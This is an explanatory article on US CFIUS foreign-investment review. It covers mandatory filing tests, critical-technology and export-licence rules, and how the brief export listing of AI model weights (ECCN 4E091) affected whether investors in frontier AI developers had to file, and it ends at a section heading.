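# Why mandatory CFIUS filings rarely reach frontier AI model developers

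## What does CFIUS review, and when must a deal be reported to it?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, and some smaller foreign investments in them, for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. CFIUS lists its other full members as the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are non-voting members, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural biotechnology. Treasury staff handle the daily work of receiving filings, sending them to the departments and telling the parties when the review period has started.

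The committee dates from 1975 and at first operated only under executive orders. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defence suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). It established the committee itself in statute in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy the commercial operations of six US ports. In 2018, as members of Congress grew uneasy about Chinese investment in American technology, it passed a third reform, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA).

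CFIUS clears a deal if it sees no unresolved risk. If it sees a risk that it thinks the parties can contain, it negotiates or imposes conditions, which lawyers call mitigation, such as limits on the investor's access to data or a government veto over certain corporate decisions. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 such agreements and conditions. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the President, who alone can prohibit it or, if it has already closed, order the investor to sell. The President has 15 days to decide. He may act only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign investor might impair national security and finds that no other law deals adequately with the danger.

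Presidents rarely prohibit a deal. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government never enforced. The targets included chip companies, wind farms and a steelmaker, but none developed AI models. Many doubtful deals end before the president decides, and with less publicity. In seven cases in 2025, the parties abandoned the deal after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or after they refused the conditions it proposed.

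### The power to review and the duty to report

A "covered transaction" is a deal that CFIUS has the legal power to review. The parties to most covered transactions have no duty to report them, though people who write about CFIUS often confuse the power to review a deal with the duty to report it.

Before the autumn of 2018, filing with CFIUS was voluntary unless the committee asked for a particular deal to be filed, as the law firm WSGR explained to clients in September 2019, and the committee could review only deals that gave a foreign investor "control" of a US business. Control was already interpreted broadly. A voting stake above 10 percent, a single board seat or a right to veto dividends could each amount to control. But the committee generally could not review a deal in which the investor took less than 10 percent and sent an observer to board meetings.

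FIRRMA expanded what CFIUS can review far more than it expanded mandatory reporting. Congress extended the committee's power to non-controlling stakes in certain sensitive businesses, with no minimum size, so a holding of 1 percent or less can qualify. CFIUS can also review changes to an existing investor's rights, such as when a passive shareholder gains control or a board seat, and arrangements designed to evade review. FIRRMA also created the first standing duties to file. CFIUS imposed the earliest of these through a temporary pilot programme in November 2018. The full regulations, the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), took effect on 13 February 2020. WSGR reviewed the draft regulations and expected them to expand the committee's jurisdiction significantly but only slightly increase the number of deals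 that parties must report.

The new category of non-controlling stake is the "covered investment". Its definition, which FindLaw's *Covered investment* reproduces from the regulations, depends on what the investor gets besides shares. A foreign investor's stake counts if it brings any one of these rights:

- access to material technical information that the business has not made public;
- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
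- a part in substantive decisions, other than by voting shares, about the business's critical technologies, its critical infrastructure or the sensitive personal data it holds on US citizens.

In the regulation's own example, a foreign corporation buys a minority stake in an American company and gains the right to nominate a director. The American company has a subsidiary that designs and makes a critical technology. The purchase is a covered investment, even if the nominee never learns anything useful. A stake that carries none of the three rights is not a covered investment, though CFIUS can still review it if it amounts to control. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are also exempt. *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025), which drew on consultations with dozens of lawyers, reports that parties seldom rely on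 this exemption because its tests are so intricate.

The three rights matter only if the company is a "TID US business". TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data, and the U.S. Code (2018) defines a category for each. The technology category covers companies that produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop critical technologies. The infrastructure category covers those that own, operate, manufacture, supply or service critical infrastructure. The data category covers those that keep or collect sensitive personal data on US citizens that someone could exploit to threaten national security.

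In CFIUS law, "critical technology" means technology on certain government control lists, mainly those for export controls. A company can build software that much of the economy depends on without making critical technology. It may still be a TID US business because of its data. According to WSGR's summary of the 2019 draft rules, health data counted as sensitive if a company held it, or intended to hold it, on at least a million people. A company whose chatbot answers medical questions for millions of Americans could plausibly meet such a test.

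Any one of the three branches is enough to give CFIUS the power to review a deal. The duty to report is narrower, and CFIUS describes two grounds for it in its annual report to Congress covering 2025. The parties to certain deals must file if the US business makes or develops critical technology. They must also file if a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID US business. So if a company is covered only because of its data, CFIUS can review a private foreign investment in it, but the parties do not have to report the deal.

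CFIUS can review many more deals than must be reported to it. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within its jurisdiction, of which it reviews 300 to 500 and intervenes in a few dozen. That would mean it reviews at most one deal in twenty. The 10,000 is a practitioners' estimate, since unreported deals can't be counted, and Heifetz's firm had guessed in 2019 that the new rules might bring in tens of thousands. The number of mandatory filings is more certain, though incomplete. CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025, and in 51 of them the parties stated that they were required to file. That count excludes any mandatory filings made in the longer form that parties may use instead of a declaration.

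### Declarations and notices

Even when filing is mandatory, parties can choose between a declaration, which is a short form, and a notice, which is the full written filing. A notice has a longer timetable and a wider range of possible outcomes.

| | Declaration | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short form | Full written filing |
| Time CFIUS has | 30-day assessment | 45-day review, then up to 45 days of investigation if needed (15 more in extraordinary circumstances) |
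| How it can end | Clearance; a request for a full notice; a statement that CFIUS cannot decide on the declaration alone; a review that CFIUS opens itself | Clearance; clearance with conditions; withdrawal; referral to the President, who has 15 days |
| Number in 2025 | 140 | 207 |

A declaration is attractive for a simple deal. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations in 2025, about two thirds, and took 30 days on average. But the parties may wait a month and then have to start again with a full notice. CFIUS requested a notice in 36 cases. In another 11, it said it could not reach a conclusion and that the parties could file a notice if they wished. The parties withdrew the remaining declaration.

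Notices take longer and more often run into difficulty. Of the 207 filed in 2025, 114 went on to the second stage, the investigation. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled in 51 of those cases, which restarts the review period and gives both sides more time to agree on conditions. Because of these refilings, there are more notices than deals. A contested case that goes to the President can take 105 days from the start of the review, or 120 with the extension, not counting the weeks of drafting or a second filing.

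The law forbids CFIUS to disclose what parties file, and the committee will neither confirm nor deny that it has received a filing. When a foreign fund buys a stake in an American AI company, outsiders therefore have no official way to learn whether CFIUS knows about the deal.

### Clearance, silence and fines

The main benefit of filing is the "safe harbour". Once CFIUS has concluded all action on a deal, neither it nor the President will reopen the matter except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material breach of the conditions. The 11 inconclusive declarations of 2025 did not receive this protection because CFIUS had not concluded action on them.

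A deal that the parties never report has no safe harbour either. CFIUS can review it at any time after closing, even years later, and the review may end in a forced sale. For most foreign investors, this risk is the only legal pressure to file, and its strength depends on how likely they think CFIUS is to look for unreported deals. Before the rules were final, WSGR noted that the wider jurisdiction might have little practical effect without a duty to file or some perceived risk in not filing.

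A party that fails to make a mandatory filing can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater (31 C.F.R. § 800.901(b), as amended by the Treasury in the Federal Register (2024)). Before the amendment took effect on 26 December 2024, the maximum was $250,000 or the value of the deal. The Treasury reasoned that some deals are priced so low that the price makes a poor cap. The amendment raises the maximum only for deals worth less than $5 million. An investor who put $500 million into an AI company without making a required filing risked a fine of up to $500 million before the amendment and risks the same today.

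No such fine is on the public record. CFIUS lists nine penalties between 2018 and 2024, the largest of which was $60 million against T-Mobile. Eight were for breaching conditions or orders, and the ninth was for a filing that contained forged documents. CFIUS also describes one mandatory declaration that was filed late. It sent only a letter recording the violation, because this was a first offence that had not harmed national security and was unlikely to. Lawyers advising on a large deal will still take seriously a maximum fine equal to the full price, but they can only guess how CFIUS would treat a company that knowingly failed to file.

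### Why a stake in an AI developer might matter

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are American examples. Its most valuable asset is its models' weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. Producing weights takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise, but they are stored as files and are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission, retrain it for other purposes, and remove the developer's safeguards.

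A foreign state that lags in AI has an obvious reason to want such a copy or, failing that, the knowledge of how to make one. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese models that Chinese developers owe much of their apparent progress to capabilities they extracted from American models. This usually involves asking a model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which produces an imitation, whereas the weights would provide the model itself. The finding is evidence only of motive, because this kind of extraction doesn't require owning shares in the American developer.

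Investment would be a slower route, but it would look lawful. No sensible developer would give a shareholder its weights, but an investor with a board seat hears about plans, security arrangements and unreleased models, and one with a right to technical information may learn how the company trains its models. A large shareholder can also press the company to form partnerships or hire particular people. Congress had these kinds of access in mind when it gave CFIUS power over small stakes with rights attached.

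Suppose a private foreign fund buys 2 percent of a frontier developer and gets a board observer seat. The developer might be a TID US business because of its users' data alone. If it is, CFIUS can review the investment, attach conditions to it, or send it to the President. But the fund and the developer can legally close the deal without telling CFIUS if nothing the developer makes is on a control list that triggers a filing and no foreign government has a large enough share in the fund.

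## How does the critical technology test decide who must file?

The filing duty most likely to affect a private investor is in section 800.401(c) of the CFIUS regulations. The eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current text. The parties to a deal can work through it as four questions:

1. Is the deal a covered transaction?
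2. Does the American company produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a critical technology?
3. Would the company need a US regulatory authorization, usually an export licence, to send that technology to the investor, or to anyone who holds a large enough share of the investor?
4. Does an exception apply?

The parties must file if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. The export in the third question is hypothetical, so the test can apply even if the company has no plan to send anything abroad and doesn't sell the technology. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Would Broaden CFIUS Mandatory Notification Requirements*, written when the Treasury proposed the test in 2020, gives the example of a manufacturing process that a company keeps to itself. In effect, the parties treat the investor as a foreign customer for every critical technology the company makes.

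### From industry codes to export licences

The first version of the filing duty was a pilot programme. The Treasury published its rules on 11 October 2018 and put them into force 30 days later, without waiting for public comment. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) justified the hurry on the grounds that technology in certain industries was changing fast and that some foreign parties were able and willing to buy stakes in American companies to influence decisions about critical technologies or obtain information about them. The Treasury argued that a comment period would give such investors time to buy stakes before the rules took effect. The programme exempted no country, partly because investors of concern had learned to route their money through entities in other jurisdictions.

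Under the pilot, the parties had to file only if the company used the critical technology in its own work in one of 27 industries or designed it specifically for one of them. The Treasury identified these industries by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System. The list included makers of aircraft, missiles, tanks, computers, semiconductors, batteries and petrochemicals, along with research in biotechnology and nanotechnology, but not software or AI. A company that trained models and did no work in the listed industries would have had to file only if it had designed a controlled item specifically for one of them, such as missile manufacturing.

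Commenters complained that the industry test was hard to apply. Some wanted the Treasury to drop the critical technology filing requirement. Others wanted to limit it to a few technologies, or to exempt biotechnology and harmless encryption software. In its January 2020 regulations, available on govinfo, the Treasury kept the industry codes for the time being but added several exemptions and said it would propose a test based on export licensing. It published the proposal that May, and the final version took effect on 15 October 2020.

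The Treasury Department said it replaced the industry codes with a test based on export controls mainly because export control agencies already decide, largely on national security grounds, which items need a licence, for which countries and for which users. The industry codes were not based on an assessment of particular items and buyers. The Treasury also expected the new test to cost companies little, since those with critical technologies know, or should know, how export controls apply to their products. It had no good count of the companies affected. Its best estimate for small businesses was 576, the number of US businesses of any kind that had received a foreign investment of less than $50 million in 2018.

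Law firms disagreed about whether the proposal would widen or narrow the duty. In *CFIUS Publishes Proposed Rule to Change Mandatory Declaration Requirements*, Dechert expected it to narrow the duty, after what the firm called an "avalanche" of declarations under the existing rules. In *Proposed Rule Could Affect Scope of Mandatory CFIUS Filings* (2020), Ropes & Gray thought the duty could extend to more critical technology companies, depending on who the investor was. Each was right about some deals, because companies outside the 27 industries came under the duty for the first time, while companies inside them no longer had to file when the investor came from a country to which they could export without a licence. AI developers' industry was not among the 27, so for them the change could mostly only widen the duty, and it did so only for those that make a listed item.

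As of August 2026, the regulation in the eCFR still included examples based on the old test. In one, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a critical technology business, with a board observer seat, and need not file because the business does not design its technology for an industry in "appendix B". The Treasury deleted appendix B in 2020. Its draft rule would have replaced the old examples, but the final rule only added new ones after them. A reader who relies on this example could wrongly conclude that a company's industry still matters.

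### Which stakes count?

The test applies to foreign takeovers and covered investments. It also applies to changes in a foreign investor's rights and to arrangements designed to evade review, both of which FIRRMA placed under the committee's authority.

Control depends on what an investor can decide, and the size of its stake is a poor guide to that. In examples from the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, a fund with 7 percent of the votes controls a company because it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and a 9 percent shareholder has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. Its board seat would still make the stake a covered investment if the company is a TID US business.

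One of the three rights that create a covered investment is access to "material nonpublic technical information", a term FIRRMA ties to critical technologies and critical infrastructure. For critical technologies, the U.S. Department of the Treasury defined it in the pilot programme as non-public information that someone would need to design, develop, test or make one. If a developer's models are not a critical technology and its training methods reveal nothing about critical infrastructure, an investor can obtain the right to see those methods without making a covered investment, even though they may be the developer's most valuable secret. A board or observer seat still creates a covered investment if the company is a TID US business on some ground.

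### What is a critical technology?

The definition in the eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* has six parts:

- defence articles and services on the United States Munitions List, which the State Department administers;
- items on the Commerce Control List, if the government controls them for certain reasons;
- nuclear equipment, materials, software and technology under the Energy Department's rules on assistance to foreign atomic energy activities;
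- nuclear facilities, equipment and material under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export and import rules;
- select agents and toxins, meaning dangerous pathogens and poisons that the government regulates;
- emerging and foundational technologies that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Most commercial technology that meets the definition does so through the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control. An item on the list is a critical technology only if the United States controls it under a multilateral regime, which is an agreement among exporting countries, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. The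 multilateral reasons include national security, missile technology, nuclear non-proliferation and the spread of chemical and biological weapons. An item that BIS lists only for another reason, such as short supply, is not a critical technology under this part of the definition.

An item that is on no list also falls outside the definition, even if another export rule requires a licence for it. The parties must therefore establish separately whether the item has the right kind of listing and whether it needs a licence for this investor. Model weights have been on the Commerce Control List under only one entry, ECCN 4E091, which BIS never enforced. Section 1758 provides another way to bring new technologies into the definition, and CFIUS takes part in identifying them.

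The company must also produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology; using it is not enough. A developer therefore does not meet this requirement merely by filling a data centre with export-controlled chips bought from another company. The Treasury clarified in January 2020 that merely checking a component's fit and form does not count as testing it. It also clarified that a company that has stopped manufacturing a critical technology, for example, remains a critical technology business if it retains the ability to manufacture it.

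### On what date do the parties judge it?

Large investments can take months to close, and the control lists can change in that time. Treasury's 2020 proposal set no date for deciding whether an item was a critical technology. One commenter asked it to use the date of the binding agreement, because BIS can change its rules with immediate effect and bring an already signed deal under the filing requirement. Treasury replied that parties could usually foresee what would be on the lists at closing, but it accepted that some changes would be outside their control and added a rule setting the date.

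The parties now use the date of the earliest of several events. In a private investment, this is normally the day they sign a binding agreement on the material terms. For a public company, it may be the day someone makes a public offer for the shares or asks shareholders for their votes in a board election. If none of these happens before the deal closes, the parties use the closing date.

In the Treasury's example, a foreign company agrees to buy 10 percent of an American manufacturer and gains the right to appoint two directors. The manufacturer makes no critical technology when the parties sign, but before the deal closes, the State Department adds one of the manufacturer's products to the Munitions List. The parties do not have to file, though the deal may still be a covered investment that CFIUS can review.

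The same rule can work against the parties, because an item that was a critical technology when they signed remains one for that deal even if BIS removes it from the list a week later. The regulation sets a date for determining whether an item is a critical technology, but not for determining whether the company would need a licence. If the licence requirement ends between signing and closing, lawyers have to judge whether the parties must still file.

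### Would the company need a licence for this investor?

"US regulatory authorization" covers permissions from four agencies, according to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.254 U.S. regulatory authorization*: a State Department licence or other approval for military items, a Commerce Department licence, an Energy Department authorization for nuclear assistance, and a specific licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One general Energy Department authorization for exports of certain nuclear technology to specified countries or entities does not count.

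The parties determine the investor's country by a company's principal place of business or an individual's nationality. They also assume that the investor would be the end user of the technology. The end user's identity can matter as much as its country, because some foreign companies are on a BIS list of parties that need a licence for items that other companies in their country can buy without one. As a result, a 5 percent stake in the same American company may require a filing from one fund but not from another.

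The parties must then apply the same test to anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investor, directly or indirectly. In the regulation's example, a company based in Country F buys an American manufacturer. The manufacturer could export its technology to Country F without a licence but would need one for Country G, and a national of Country G owns 25 percent of the buyer. The parties must file because of that shareholder. A commenter asked the Treasury to raise the threshold to 50 percent. The Treasury refused, saying that an owner with less than half the votes could still have significant influence over the American business and its technology.

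For indirect holdings, the regulation treats a parent as if it owned all of its subsidiary. Suppose company X is the parent of company Y and owns 60 percent of it, and Y holds 30 percent of the votes in the investor. X's indirect share counts as 30 percent, whereas multiplying the two holdings would give 18 percent, which is under the threshold. The parties must therefore check whether the target company would need a licence to export to X. They also add together the holdings of investors who act in concert or belong to the same foreign government, so two agencies of one government with 15 percent each count as one group with 30 percent.

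Investment funds have their own rule because the investors who supply most of a fund's money often have little say in how it is run. If a general partner primarily directs the fund, the parties look for anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the general partner and disregard the limited partners' shares. A foreign pension scheme could therefore supply 40 percent of a fund's capital and not count in this part of the analysis, while someone who owns 25 percent of the small firm that manages the fund would count.

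### Which exceptions remove the duty?

Export law contains many licence exceptions, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as permissions to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. When deciding whether they must file with CFIUS, the parties must ignore all but three of these exceptions. These three cover certain unrestricted technology and software, certain encryption products, and exports under one part of the Strategic Trade Authorization, which serves close partners of the United States.

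In one of the regulation's examples, an American company needs a licence to export its technology to the investor's country but can use a licence exception that is not among the three that remove the filing requirement. The parties must still file, even though the company could lawfully export the technology without seeking approval. The Treasury's proposal also included a case in which the company could use the Strategic Trade Authorization, which is one of the three, so the parties would not have to file. The Treasury chose the three exceptions on national security grounds but did not explain why each qualified and others did not.

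The encryption exception matters most to ordinary software companies, since much software contains encryption. According to a Sheppard Mullin article in the National Law Review, it exempts much common mass-market and open-source encryption from the licence requirement, and so from the filing duty. But the company must have completed whatever steps export law requires before a shipment, even if it never intends to ship. It can classify some products itself, but for others it must send BIS a classification request and wait 30 days. A company that skipped these steps because it had no foreign customers could fail to qualify for the exception when it takes foreign investment.

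Other exceptions concern the investor:

- The exempt investors from four allied countries, whom the regulations call excepted investors, need not file even when they take control.
- A foreign investor that holds its stake solely through an entity with a security clearance need not file if that entity operates under a government-approved agreement to contain foreign influence.
- An investment fund need not file if a general partner manages it exclusively, and that general partner is either not a foreign person or ultimately under the exclusive control of US nationals. The fund's foreign limited partners must not be able to control it.

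Another exception covers deals in which a foreign investor takes control of a certified US airline. Commenters asked for a broader waiver for "trusted investors" whom CFIUS had already examined. The Treasury declined in January 2020, saying it first wanted more data on mandatory declarations.

The fund exception matters most to start-ups that raise venture capital. It lets foreign institutions invest in American technology companies through American managers without filing each time. It does not cover a limited partner who also gets something extra, such as access to a company's non-public technical information. In the regulation's example, an exempt fund buys 10 percent of a critical technology company and appoints a director, and one foreign limited partner separately receives such information. The fund does not have to file, but that partner's indirect investment is a covered investment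 that the parties must report.

By contrast, a foreign limited partner who stays passive is not making a covered investment. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, such a partner can even sit on the fund's advisory board, but only if the board has no power over the fund's investment decisions. The partner must also be unable to control the fund or dismiss its manager unilaterally, and must receive none of the sensitive rights in the company.

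### A billion-dollar example

Suppose a private, foreign-managed foreign fund pays $1 billion for 5 percent of an American AI developer and a board observer seat. The fund does not qualify as an excepted investor, and no foreign government has a substantial interest in it. The developer holds enough sensitive data on its users to be a TID US business.

In the first case, the developer's only sensitive technology is its model weights, which are on no control list. The observer seat makes the stake a covered investment, and the user data gives CFIUS the power to review it. But the developer makes no critical technology, so the parties have no duty to file on this ground, even though a rival state might value the weights more than anything on the Munitions List.

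Now suppose the developer also designs its own AI chip. BIS lists the design for reasons of regional stability, and the developer would need a licence to send it to the fund's home country. None of the three licence exceptions is available, so the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. If they sign and file on 1 March, they can close on 31 March, or sooner if CFIUS clears the deal or tells them it cannot reach a conclusion on the declaration. The regulation does not make them wait for clearance after the 30 days. If they don't file, they risk a fine of up to $1 billion.

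In the final case, the company still makes the chip, but the fund has no observer seat. The fund gets shares and ordinary votes, but no technical information and no part in decisions about the technology. Its stake does not give it control and is not a covered investment, so the parties have no duty to file, even though the fund has paid the same $1 billion for a share in a company that makes a licensed item.

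| The fund's rights | The developer's sensitive technology | Can CFIUS review the stake? | Must the parties file on this ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer seat | Model weights on no control list | Yes, because of the user data | No |
| Observer seat | A listed chip design that needs a licence for the fund's country | Yes | Yes |
| No special rights | The same chip design | No | No |

Small changes can reverse these results. If the developer could export the chip design to the fund's home country without a licence, the observer seat alone would not require a filing. A filing would be required if someone from a country where the export does need a licence owned 30 percent of the fund's general partner, but not if that person owned 20 percent and had no connection to the other owners. If the fund bought its shares with no special rights and negotiated an observer seat two years later, the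 parties would have to file before the fund gained the seat, even though no shares changed hands.

Whatever the size of the investment, a deal must meet two conditions before the parties have to file. The investor must get control or one of the listed rights, and the company must make a critical technology that it could not send to that investor without a licence or one of the three exceptions. The parties can decide the first condition in their contract. For example, a fund that wants to avoid a filing can give up its seat. The second condition depends mostly on the agencies that write the control lists. BIS could therefore require many investors in AI developers to file, without any change to the CFIUS regulations, by listing model weights for one of the qualifying reasons and requiring a licence to export them.

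## Have model weights ever been export-controlled, and did that create a duty to file?

Model weights were on the Commerce Control List from 13 January 2025 until 19 November 2026, under an entry (ECCN 4E091) that BIS never enforced. Even so, CFIUS law treats an item with that kind of listing as a critical technology. Read literally, the CFIUS regulations would have required most foreign investors to file before taking a board or observer seat at a developer whose weights the entry covered. No agency appears to have said publicly whether it accepts that reading.

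### From the 2018 law to the first control on weights

The annual defence bill that Congress passed in August 2018 contained both FIRRMA and the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 of the latter required the executive branch to identify emerging and foundational technologies that were essential to national security and not covered by existing lists, and required the Commerce Department to control their export. The CFIUS definition of critical technology includes anything controlled under section 1758, so the government could bring a new technology under export controls and into the CFIUS system at once.

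That November, BIS asked the public how it should define and identify emerging technologies, and how controlling them would affect American leadership in these fields. It listed 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning, and gave neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing as examples. No general control on AI followed. The closest was a temporary control in January 2020 on one kind of software, which trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. BIS listed that software for reasons of regional stability, so a company that made it had a critical technology, but the listing did not cover language models.

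BIS later focused mostly on hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) recounts that from October 2022 BIS expanded controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, though at an uneven pace, mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build frontier models. Model weights remained off the control list. The January 2025 rule would have imposed the first export controls on them, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

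Between 2018 and the end of 2024, a developer whose only sensitive technology was its models made no critical technology, so its foreign investors had no duty to file with CFIUS on that ground.

### Why published models and remote use fall outside the rules

Some models would have stayed outside export control even if BIS had listed weights earlier. BIS's Export Administration Regulations do not apply to "published" technology, which section 734.7 defines as technology that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. A developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download has published them, and requiring a licence would then achieve little because foreign governments can download them too. Published weights also can't be a critical technology through the Commerce Control List, so a foreign investor in a company that publishes the weights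 of all its models would have no duty to file because of those models.

Most frontier developers keep their best weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS has long held, in several advisory opinions, that a company does not export commercial software merely by hosting it on an American server and letting people abroad use it there. The users must be unable to download the software, and they must not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS also advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. So when an American chatbot answers a question from someone in Jakarta, the developer exports no weights.

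The remote-access position helps a developer sell abroad, but it does not settle whether an investor must file with CFIUS. The filing test is based on a hypothetical export of the technology itself, so even a developer that has only ever sold remote access must apply it as if it were exporting the model weights. Before 2025 this was easy, because no entry on the control list covered weights.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

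BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. It imposed a worldwide licence requirement on them and capped how much computing power many countries could import. It also added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover model weights. In the opening of the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that more capable models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives amateurs protocols and troubleshooting advice.

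The entry, which the eCFR reproduces in full, covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are any values the model learns in training, including its weights. The operation count includes the mathematical steps of initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection.

BIS gave a method for counting the operations needed to train a simple network. For a network with N parameters, each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, when the training process calculates how to adjust each parameter. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. By this method, a language model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data, each roughly a word fragment.

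BIS anticipated that developers might keep the official count low by training on text generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, if a developer trained a new model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, 40 percent of them on unpublished text from an older unpublished model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the two training runs would total 1.2 × 10²⁶. The entry would therefore cover the new model even though its own training fell short of the threshold.

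BIS also left several kinds of model out:

- The entry did not cover published weights.
- A private model built from a published one was also outside the entry, unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more than 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.

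Because of the last exclusion, the real threshold could rise over time. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, private weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered. BIS added that the figure should not fall as training methods improved. A developer could rely on any published guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling on its own model.

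Lawyers called the models still covered "closed-weight". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) defined the term as models whose weights are not published, which matches the entry. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined it as models whose weights are fixed and cannot be modified further. That is misleading, because a developer can keep fine-tuning private weights without taking them outside the entry. Jones Day also told clients that the control would apply to the next generation of models, which suggests that few developers, if any, had covered weights when the rule came out.

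### Who would have needed a licence?

The licence requirement applied to every destination. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in an online collection of AI governance documents, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

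A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), allowed developers to send covered weights to companies based in the listed places without applying for a licence. The recipient could not be in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and had to store the weights in a facility that met detailed security conditions. It had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, limit how fast data could leave those devices over any connection, and vet the staff who had access.

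Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. BIS waived the licence requirement for model weights for permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed places, which include the United States. American laboratories could therefore continue to employ foreign researchers without seeking a licence for each one. An investor's representative on the board would not ordinarily be such an employee.

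The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, or with its security conditions until 15 January 2026. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the licence exceptions were available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

### How the listing changed the filing test

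In the earlier example, a private foreign fund pays $1 billion for 5 percent of an American developer and a board observer seat. The developer designs no chips, and its most sensitive technology is its model weights. If ECCN 4E091 covers those weights, the result of the export part of the filing test changes.

BIS listed the weights for reasons of regional stability and anti-terrorism. A regional stability control brings an item within the CFIUS definition of critical technology, though an anti-terrorism control alone does not. The listing therefore made the weights a critical technology, and a developer that produced them became a TID US business even if it held no sensitive data.

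Because the requirement was worldwide, the developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to any foreign fund, unless one of the three licence exceptions recognised by the CFIUS regulations applied. AIA is not one of the three. The Treasury chose them in 2020, more than four years before BIS created AIA, and did not add it later. The Strategic Trade Authorization is one of the three, but 4E091 ruled out its use for the close partners it normally serves. The other two do not fit the complete weights of a private model, because one deals with encryption products and the other with unrestricted technology, such as operating instructions and bug fixes for products that customers already have.

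Under AIA, a developer could therefore have sent its weights to a German company with a secure data centre without applying for a licence, but a German fund would still have had to file before taking an observer seat at the same developer. The table applies the literal text to four private funds. It assumes that the weights are covered, that exporters must comply with the licence requirement, and that no exemption applies because of a fund's structure or shareholders.

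| Fund taking an observer seat | Could the developer use AIA to send it weights? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| French | Yes, if the storage is secure enough | Yes |
| Emirati | No, and BIS would presume refusal of a licence | Yes |
| British, not an excepted investor | Yes, if the storage is secure enough | Yes |
| British, an excepted investor | Yes, if the storage is secure enough | No |

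CFIUS rules exempt the British fund in the last row because of who the investor is, not because of the AIA exception. Investors from most of the 18 partners had no such exemption.

The listing also affected which stakes CFIUS could review. Although ECCN 4E091 controlled the export only of model parameters, a developer's private training methods could count as material non-public technical information while weights were listed, because the company uses those methods to make the weights. An investor who received a right to see them could therefore be making a covered investment even without a board or observer seat.

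### BIS abandons the rule but leaves it in the regulations

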